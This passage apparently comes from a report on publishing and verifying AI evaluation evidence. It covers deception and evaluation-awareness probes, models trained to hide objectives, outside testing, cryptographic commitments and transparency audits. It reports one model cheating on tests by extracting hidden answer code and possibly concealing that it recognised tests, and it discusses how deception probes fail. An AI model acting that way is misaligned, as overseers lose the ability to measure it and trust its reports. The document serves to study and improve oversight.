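Another control is a classifier given only the text. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four open-weight models. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 across the models with text alone, and rose to about 0.99 with activations. Reporting only the 0.99 would make the activations look far more informative than they were, especially for the model that reached 0.91 on text alone. Text baselines are most useful when the wording is deliberately misleading. On 220 such requests, probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) identified the kind of capability a request called for 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

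The most demanding control is to test the probe on examples from a new source. When Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the training examples, the model had a hidden instruction to lie, and the probes may have partly detected traces of that instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that teams should give up on a universal deception probe and match each probe to a specific threat.

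*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that wording or format cues can make a probe's results badly misleading. A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat looked nearly perfect. But when Devbunova rewrote real users' requests as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, because it had learned to recognize the format of benchmarks. Training on both formats in both contexts cut the error to 7.2%. Even this probe may have learned something other than context, since all the "real use" examples, and none of the "test" examples, came from one collection of chats.

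### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used activation probes to test whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly. They reported on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They built a probe for every layer from 203 short prompts, then tested the probes on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a separate collection labelled by test or real-use context. For each model, they kept the layer whose probe performed best. They concluded that the distance between AUROC and 0.5 follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in model size multiplies that distance by the same factor. If this were right, developers could forecast the evaluation awareness of models they hadn't yet built.

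The paper links to its code, but gives the AUROC values only as points on graphs. Choosing the best layer on the test questions inflates the results, probably more for large models, which usually have more layers to choose from. The main analysis leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, partly over concerns about contamination, and the appendix shows that they don't follow the trend. The appendix names only ten models from the other families, so the count of 15 appears to include some of the excluded Qwen models.

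Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same prompts and test questions on 11 models, with more sizes per family, and published the values:

| Family | Best AUROC, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 0.711; 1.5B: 0.791; 3B: 0.792; 7B: 0.690; 14B: 0.754; 32B: 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.756; 9B: 0.660; 27B: 0.586 |
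| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.873; 3B: 0.694 |

The Qwen scores go up and down, the Gemma scores fall, and one of the smallest models has the highest score. Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the test questions and found no sign of it. Manek tested different model versions from Chaudhary and colleagues, and chose the best layer in the same way, so the original measurements could still be right. But the law isn't much use for forecasting, because it fails in neighbouring versions of the same model families.

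Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and found a weak trend with model size. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17. Their activation probes also did best on a 1B Llama 3.2 model, with an AUROC of 0.86, which supports Manek's most surprising number. Across models, the probe scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models sorted the transcripts.

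### Models with a known hidden objective

To test a lie detector, researchers need lies they can identify with confidence. They can produce such lies by training a model to pursue a particular objective and deny having it. Because they chose the objective, they know the right answer.

The neatest test is in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), where two models denied having the same hidden goal but only one had been trained to have it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text-only classifier would have had no basis for telling them apart. An activation probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probe was trained mainly on falsehoods that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation,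 so it couldn't simply have learned to distinguish these two models. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their 163,016 training transcripts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a larger collection, *AuditBench*, of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, compared with 58% when it had a tool that generated many varied text completions. Tools for examining activations helped somewhat on the models trained on documents, but made little difference on those trained on conversations. A team that tests its method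 on one such model should say how that model acquired its secret, since some secrets are much easier to find than others.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of these but falsely flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the probe flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged outputs, or about 15%, are deceptive.

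The probe could still be useful, because a reviewer could find 90 of the 100 deceptive outputs by reading 585 outputs instead of 10,000. But a single alarm is not proof of deception. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a probe can catch deception with few false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims by agents, and it had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest turns, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at a 2% false alarm rate and all of them at 5%. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts, so it could detect signs of deception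 in the transcripts but not signs that existed only inside the agents.

### What a probe cannot establish

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues did this at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the activations along the direction that separated tests from real use. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose or fell by 7.5 percentage points depending on which way they shifted them, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. This is better evidence than any AUROC that the information affects the model's behaviour.

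A failed probe also does not show that the information is missing. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes for truth trained only on cooperative conversations scored close to 0 on deceptive ones. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranked false above true, so the information was still there. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.0.

It is even harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without planning to mislead her. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Models with implanted objectives don't fully solve this, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief they tried to give it. A probe trained on reflexes and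 role-play might work on strategic deception, but there are few undisputed examples to test it on.

### Why small teams can do this work

Recording activations requires only one pass of the model over each text, so it takes much less compute than generating long answers. The model needs no further training, and a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,097 parameters. Devbunova ran all the experiments on that model with a single A100 processor. Chaudhary and colleagues used about 30 hours on H200 processors, which would cost $120 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. Manek is an independent researcher who worked with a small computing grant. Someone using a closed model through an ordinary API can't do the same work, because the API doesn't provide the activations.

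The dataset can also be small. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, a lie detector built from 100 transcripts with one layer of activations slightly outperformed one built from 3,000 transcripts without activations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples, which are easy to find, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. They warn that spam is a simple concept and that the method may not work for subtler misbehaviour.

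### Open and proprietary reports

To repeat an activation probe, other people need more than the general steps for re-running a test:

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| The layer and token position | The weights *w* fit only the activations they came from. |
| The labelled training and test examples | Others can look for wrong labels and wording cues. |
| The probe's weights, *w* and *b* | Others can try the same probe on new text instead of training a similar one. |
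| The threshold and how the team chose it | It determines how many cases the probe catches and how many alarms are false. |
| The random seeds, with the result of every run | Some of Goyal and colleagues' charts show only the best of 64 runs. |
| The probes that failed | The best of 80 layers will look good partly by luck. |

Devbunova's package comes close to this. It includes the datasets, the code for every stage, the seed, the sample size and the instructions for rewriting prompts. Its main finding is that a probe failed. The paper lists ten layers but gives results for only five, though anyone with a suitable processor can compute the rest.

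Some commercial reports offer much less. One company sells scans that compare the internal responses of two models to a fixed set of inputs. According to a sample report from September 2026, a scan using 24 inputs found a difference from the fourth of 22 blocks onwards. The report gives the date, hardware and software versions. It also describes sensible checks, in which the scan found no difference in 16 comparisons of a model with itself and located deliberate damage at the right depth in all 18 trials. But the company does not disclose the inputs, the raw measurements or the threshold for counting something as a difference.

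Keeping the inputs secret makes them unlikely to end up in a model's training data, as with Dyno's unpublished sequences, but keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. A low enough threshold would count almost any change as a difference. Comparing a model with itself can't reveal that the threshold is too low, because there is no change to detect. The company doesn't claim that the difference is large or harmful. It advises the customer to treat the second model as a different model and rerun the full set of evaluations, which a careful customer would have done anyway.

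## Vouching for results whose evidence stays private

A team that has to keep evidence private, such as dangerous test questions or a closed model's weights, can let an outsider see it and report on it. The team can also use cryptography or special hardware to prove something narrower, such as that a results file hasn't changed since a certain date.

### Outside testers

An outside tester gets access to a model, and often to internal information about it, then writes a report that readers can only partly check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of arrangement. In independent evaluations, outside organisations run their own tests on an early version of the model. In methodology reviews, they examine OpenAI's tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about how much it helped.

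OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI used a methodology review, in which reviewers studied the method and results and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

OpenAI invites the testers and offers to pay all of them, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but a tester who hopes to be invited again may still have some reason to be lenient. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one contract excerpt that OpenAI published, the outputs of any unreleased model version are confidential. Helpful-only versions normally stay unreleased, so testers may need OpenAI's permission to publish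 some of their most informative results even after the product is released.

Testers often have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is little time to investigate a strange result. The two organisations ran different tests, so the figures don't establish a trend.

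In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, but this outside assessment relied partly on other, self-reported benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

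OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR wrote that it hadn't changed any conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A second tester can help with results that are hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested the same model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in those tests, the model's outputs mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's had. The model might have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. METR had seen it reason a good deal about the evaluation environment, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

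Government testers also depend on what developers give them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research as assistants in an AI laboratory. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. If GPT-5 had considered sabotage and decided against it, the testers would have been less likely to find out.

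### Who can change the report

METR doesn't take payment for its assessments. METR lives mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free model access from them. It also needs their cooperation to see anything private. Its assessments in 2026 gave companies quite different powers over the text:

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the company could do |
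|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Internal models, their raw reasoning and private information | Redact its own information or leave without public notice, but not veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approve or refuse publication |
| Anthropic's case on misaligned models, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact the review |
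| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on its four-company pilot, says that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one joined and then withdrew when the findings looked bad.

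The November assessment was the deepest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

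*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions in the October review, although it could have vetoed all of it. Those reviewers had read only the Risk Report, while the embedded team had seen far more material that Anthropic wanted to protect. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a tester's independence, because a report with none may come from a tester who saw very little.

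Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the announcement, quotes terms under which Anthropic can't veto publication and can redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms are better for readers than those of the November assessment, which came out three weeks later but let Anthropic redact anything non-public.

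A tester who has seen the full text can also vouch for the company's redactions. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that none of the five removed much that the public needed to understand the risk, though it would have labelled one of them differently.

METR has published criticism despite its close relationships with companies. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This published disagreement is a good reason to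 believe METR when it agrees with the company.

### Hash commitments

A team can also keep a results file private and later prove, without relying on a tester, that it hasn't altered the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files that share one. So if a team publishes the hash of a results file today and the file itself next year, readers can compute the file's hash and confirm that it matches the published one.

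Suppose a model gets 420 of 500 private questions right. Before release, the team puts a random value in front of the score and publishes a hash of the combined number. For a toy example simple enough to check on a calculator, let the hash be the remainder after squaring the number and dividing by 9,973. If the random value is 731, the combined number is 731,420 and its hash is 12, so the team publishes 12. Later it reveals 731 and 420, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If it claimed 430 instead, the combined number would be 731,430 and readers would get a hash of 8,094, which doesn't match the published 12.

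The random value keeps the result secret until the team reveals it. Without it, a reader could hash all 501 possible scores and see which matched. The toy function is too weak for real use, because a dishonest team could find, in about 5,000 tries, a new random value that makes 430 hash to 12. The widely used SHA-256 has 2^256 possible hashes, which makes the same search infeasible. A real random value also has to be much longer than three digits.

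Making a commitment takes almost no effort, but it proves only that the contents stayed the same. The team could have invented the 420 or used a very easy test. It could also run ten tests, publish ten hashes in different places and reveal only the best result. A single public, dated list of all the team's commitments would show which ones it never opened, but not which tests it ran without a commitment.

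If the team publishes the hash of the questions before training starts, readers also know that it didn't choose the questions to suit the finished model, though it may still have trained the model on them.

A team that can't reveal all its questions could reveal a sample. For a test of 500 questions, it would hash each question separately, together with the model's answer, the mark and a fresh random value, and publish all the hashes. An outsider would then pick 20 at random for the team to reveal. If the team had marked 50 wrong answers as right, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The other 480 questions would stay private. Even a sample of questions about weapons may be too dangerous to publish, but the team could show it to a government institute instead.

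### Signed weights

Signing solves a different problem by showing that a report and a downloaded model belong together. The publisher hashes every weight file and lists the hashes next to the test results. It then signs the whole document with a private key, a number that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then hash the downloaded files and compare. If somebody has changed a single weight or swapped in a compressed version, the hashes won't match.

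Hashing is quick even for very large models. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at its usual precision, which a computer reading one gigabyte a second could hash in under 15 minutes. A hobbyist's 8-billion-parameter model would take well under a minute.

As with Llama 4 Maverick, readers still have to trust the publisher about which files it tested. An outside tester's signature is stronger evidence if the tester hashed the weights itself. For closed models, readers have no files to hash, so they can't use a published hash to check which model answers their requests.

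### Tests inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. When the program starts, the processor hashes the code. It can then use a key from the chip's manufacturer to sign a statement, called an attestation, that this exact code produced a certain output.

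*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) applies this to AI testing. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test, both encrypted, so the audit can go ahead even if neither is willing to show its files to the other. The sealed program runs the test, and readers get the score with an attestation that ties it to a particular model, test and program. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

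Readers have to trust the chip and its manufacturer, and someone has to inspect the program, because code that always prints 84% would also receive a valid attestation. Physical access is a serious weakness. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware using equipment attached to the computer's memory. A developer that runs the test in its own data centre has this access, so an independent host would be safer.

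The model runs much as it would outside the sealed area, so the overhead is modest if the hardware can hold a model of that size. The sealed program can't stop the developer from running the test elsewhere first and requesting an attestation only after getting a score it likes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip, because it shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing private inputs such as a model's weights. To prove a test score, the developer first commits to the weights. It then expresses the model's calculations as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated answers to the test questions. Readers can check the proof with a short program.

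In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, South and colleagues (2024) combined zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, into certificates for scores on public test data. They showed that the method could work for any standard neural network, but the computing it needed varied widely with the model. The models they used as examples were far smaller than today's leading language models.

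Anthropic has since brought the method closer to practical use with FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). One purpose is to detect a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only some of their weights for each token.) If the same overhead applied to a whole evaluation, a run that normally costs $100 would cost $7,000 to $9,500. A laboratory could afford that for a short multiple-choice test, but a long agent test that normally costs $50,000 would cost at least $3.5 million.

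The proof covers only the calculation, so it can't rule out contamination. If the model's output is partly random, the developer could also try many seeds and prove only the run with the best score, unless it had to commit to a seed in advance or use one that someone else chose.

### Audrey Tang's replayable safety cases

In 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed combining several of these methods. The proposal concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Outside auditors may examine a safety case before a release, but the public can't confirm that the auditors tested the model now in use or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang contrasted this with operating systems, where people can identify every component by its hash.

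The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs the system card's tests in trusted hardware, which records the full transcripts and attests to them.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be released on conditions set in advance, such as when public models already match or exceed it on every tracked risk.

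Once the model is public, anyone could check the hash and replay the tests. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The first step is difficult. A replay may need the original hardware and software, because different chips can lead to different answers even without random sampling, as the outside test of Spark-X2.5 showed. Many products also combine a model with classifiers and hidden instructions, which would need hashes too. An agent test that used the live internet can't be replayed exactly.

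The escrow raises bigger problems. Whoever holds the copy would be an attractive target for thieves, and nobody can take back weights after releasing them. People could also disagree about whether public models had caught up on every risk, particularly if the developer made the decision. If the transcripts contain dangerous biological information, the recorded tests might have to stay private long after the weights came out.

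The claims themselves may not be ready for this kind of checking. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wasn't responding to Tang but worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Replaying a poor test perfectly wouldn't improve it, but a complete record would help other researchers see what was wrong with it, so the two concerns don't really conflict.

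### Choosing a method

Simple methods are enough for a small team that releases open weights. The team can sign the files, list their hashes beside the scores, and commit to any private questions before training. Readers can run the model themselves, so a more demanding proof would add little.

A company that wants to prove a closed model's score on an ordinary benchmark could use trusted hardware now, ideally on a machine it doesn't control. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense for short tests when readers have strong reasons to distrust both the company and the hardware. If the benchmark's owner also wants to keep the questions secret, trusted hardware is the better choice, because the methods above prove scores on questions that readers can see.

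Claims that a model is safe enough to release, or can't help build a weapon, need outside testers, because no proof can show whether a test was hard enough or whether it drew out the model's best performance. Testers should have access to versions without safeguards, enough time to follow up odd results, and the right to publish their conclusions and describe any redactions. They should also record the hash of the version they tested, which takes almost no effort and would let someone check later whether the company released that version.

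## How much teams publish and why most leave evidence out

Most teams don't publish even the settings they used to get their evaluation scores, although a small team could sign its model weights and list their hashes in an afternoon. Several groups of researchers have counted what is missing, but the reasons are harder to establish because few developers have publicly explained why they left something out.

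### Settings behind published scores

The largest count comes from the *Evaluation Cards* audit of June 2026, for which Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, drawing on common evaluation harnesses, public leaderboards and contributions from others. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and checked whether the record for each gave the temperature and the cap on answer length. For agent tests, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of combinations.

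This is a lenient standard, since a record could meet it without including the seed or the hardware. The cap was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 89% lacked both. No record for agent tests included the plan or the limits.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained 0.0%. That zero probably exaggerates the problem, because the audit measured only what had reached the database. A developer may describe its settings in a technical report that no converter reads, as Nous Research did for Hermes 4. Searching the original documents would surely turn up a few of the missing settings, but a person comparing hundreds of models can't do that for each one, so the audit fairly measures the information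 such a person has to work with.

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, often an outsider. Results that came only from the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure isn't necessarily reassuring, because it would also be low if developers published hardly any safety benchmark scores.

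When several parties reported results, how often they disagreed depends on how the results are grouped. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, but in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric. Some of those 94 differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. Still, a reader who has one score without the test settings can't tell whether a second tester would have confirmed it.

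The benchmarks are also poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 things a reader might want to know about a benchmark and its results, such as what it is meant to measure and its known limits. The median benchmark documented 10.7% of them, the equivalent of three.

### Reports on social impact

Many of the same researchers had already compared what developers and outsiders publish about a model's effects on society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers had published at release and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven topics:

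- bias
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental cost
- privacy
- financial cost
- the labour of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a topic it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.62.

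The method accounts for part of this gap. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for these topics, so most of those papers were written specifically to report such a test. A developer's release report has to cover everything about a model, and it scored 0 on any topic it skipped. The comparison is therefore useful for finding where this information is published, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders are more careful.

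Company averages need similar caution because they leave out some of what companies publish. Meta averaged 1.18, Google 1.17, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. A company can publish hundreds of pages that include almost nothing about privacy or energy use. Anthropic's system cards are among the longest in the industry, but many of their pages cover weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour, which the study didn't count.

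Some companies used to publish more. Meta got full marks for reporting on bias with its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3, and 0 or 1 for each later release in the study. Across all developers, reporting on bias and environmental impact declined after mid-2023. The overall average is more erratic, at 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 for those released in the third, and some early quarters included only one or two models.

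### Open-weight models and hobbyist cards

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They proposed four evaluation standards, PE1 to PE4, for the particular risks of weights that anyone can download. One family met all four standards, and most met none. Developers whose models met none may still have published many scores from the usual tests, which were designed for models that stay on the developer's servers.

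Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested how the model behaved after malicious fine-tuning, a practice that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls uncommon. The paper adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

The best counts for small teams come from Hugging Face. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keywords to find the sections in each model card in an October 2022 snapshot of the site. Developers had filled in a training section in 74.3% of cards, but an evaluation section in only 15.4%. Since fewer than half of the models had a card, about 6.6% of all models had an evaluation section. Many of those sections described the test data without giving a score, and 26.9% were found to report results, though the sentence-by-sentence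 analysis may well have missed scores in tables.

Evaluation sections were more common among popular models, appearing in 47% of the 100 cards for the most downloaded models. The average model on the site may be an abandoned experiment whose card nobody reads, so the figure for popular models is a better guide to what people who download models see.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, repeated the exercise with a snapshot from July 2024 and compared it with the one from 2022. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects:

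| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 32,111 (43%) | 461,181 (60%) |
| Cards with a section on risks | 5,546 (17%) | 64,116 (14%) |
| Cards kept after removing duplicate risk text | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

Model cards became more common, but a smaller share of them discussed risks. Of the 64,116 risk sections in 2024, 52,983 contained only the site's default text, a placeholder where the publisher is meant to add information. A tool that counts headings would have counted these sections as documentation.

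Copied text isn't always a fault, because the same warnings may apply to ten compressed versions of one model. But warnings copied from a base model may not fit a fine-tuned one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper based on 500 Hugging Face cards, argues that existing frameworks for cards don't give users enough information about which models a release descends from, how it got its safety training and how it behaved in tests.

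### Company rankings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, is one of two indices that compare the large developers. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from training data to the effects of a released model. In the edition published in December 2025, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

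In the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower.

The two indices measure different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it isn't evidence that IBM's models are safer than other companies' models. A company with less capable models may also have less to hide.

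### The reasons, and how good the evidence is

The most direct evidence on motives comes from ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues conducted for the social-impact study in September and October 2025. Five interviewees worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and asked mainly about social impact. The interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. The grades below are also based on the counts above and companies' statements about particular omissions.

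| Reason | Who it affects most | What it can justify leaving out | Evidence that it is a real motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time and computing cost | Both, but hobbyists sooner | New, expensive tests | Fair |
| Release deadlines | Large laboratories | Almost anything, for a few weeks | Weak |
| Lack of skill | Hobbyists | Tests the team can't run properly | Fair |
| Contamination | Anyone with private questions | The questions, and logs that quote them | Weak, though the danger is real |
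| Hazardous detail | Large laboratories | Dangerous questions and answers | Good |
| Trade secrets | Large laboratories | Training data, hidden instructions, full reasoning | Good |
| Fear of bad results or lawsuits | Mostly large laboratories | Nothing that bears on a claim the team makes | Good, but from few people |
| Little penalty for silence | Both | Nothing | Fair |

None of these reasons justifies withholding everything permanently. Even a laboratory whose test is too dangerous to publish can say that it ran the test, how many questions the test had and which version of the model it used.

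### Cost, deadlines and skill

Documenting a test takes much less work than running one. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 models, and each took about 40 minutes. The researcher knew the field well, so a beginner might need longer. But the cards described other people's models, and the person who built a model would already know most of the facts. Raw outputs need little storage space. If a model writes 8,000 tokens on each of 500 questions, at about four characters a token, the answers take up 16 megabytes. Work and storage therefore can't explain why a team that has already run a test leaves out the temperature it used.

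Cost can explain why a team never ran a test. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super needs eight H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor, a 20-hour agent test would cost $640, and five repeats would cost $3,200. This is a small expense for a company, but it is a thousand times what closestfriend spent on training the Brie adapter. Tests that involve malicious fine-tuning also require paying for the training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies this added cost as an obstacle to testing the thousands of models on sites like Hugging Face.

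A shortage of staff can limit evaluation more than a shortage of processors. One interviewee at a non-profit blamed a lack of researchers, and one at a company said that designing new ways to measure social impact was "incredibly time consuming". That is a good reason for having no result on a topic where nobody knows what to measure, but not for omitting a maths benchmark, which already has a scoring rule.

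There isn't much evidence that release deadlines are the main reason developers leave things out, though the explanation is plausible. If it were right, developers would publish much of the missing evidence in the months after release. In the social-impact study, only 191 of developers' 1,493 evaluation results (13%) came out then or later, although these later reports tended to be more thorough. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared about a year and a half after the model, when many people had presumably already decided whether to use it. A tight schedule can explain a card that is two weeks late, but a company that still hasn't published after a year has evidently given other things priority.

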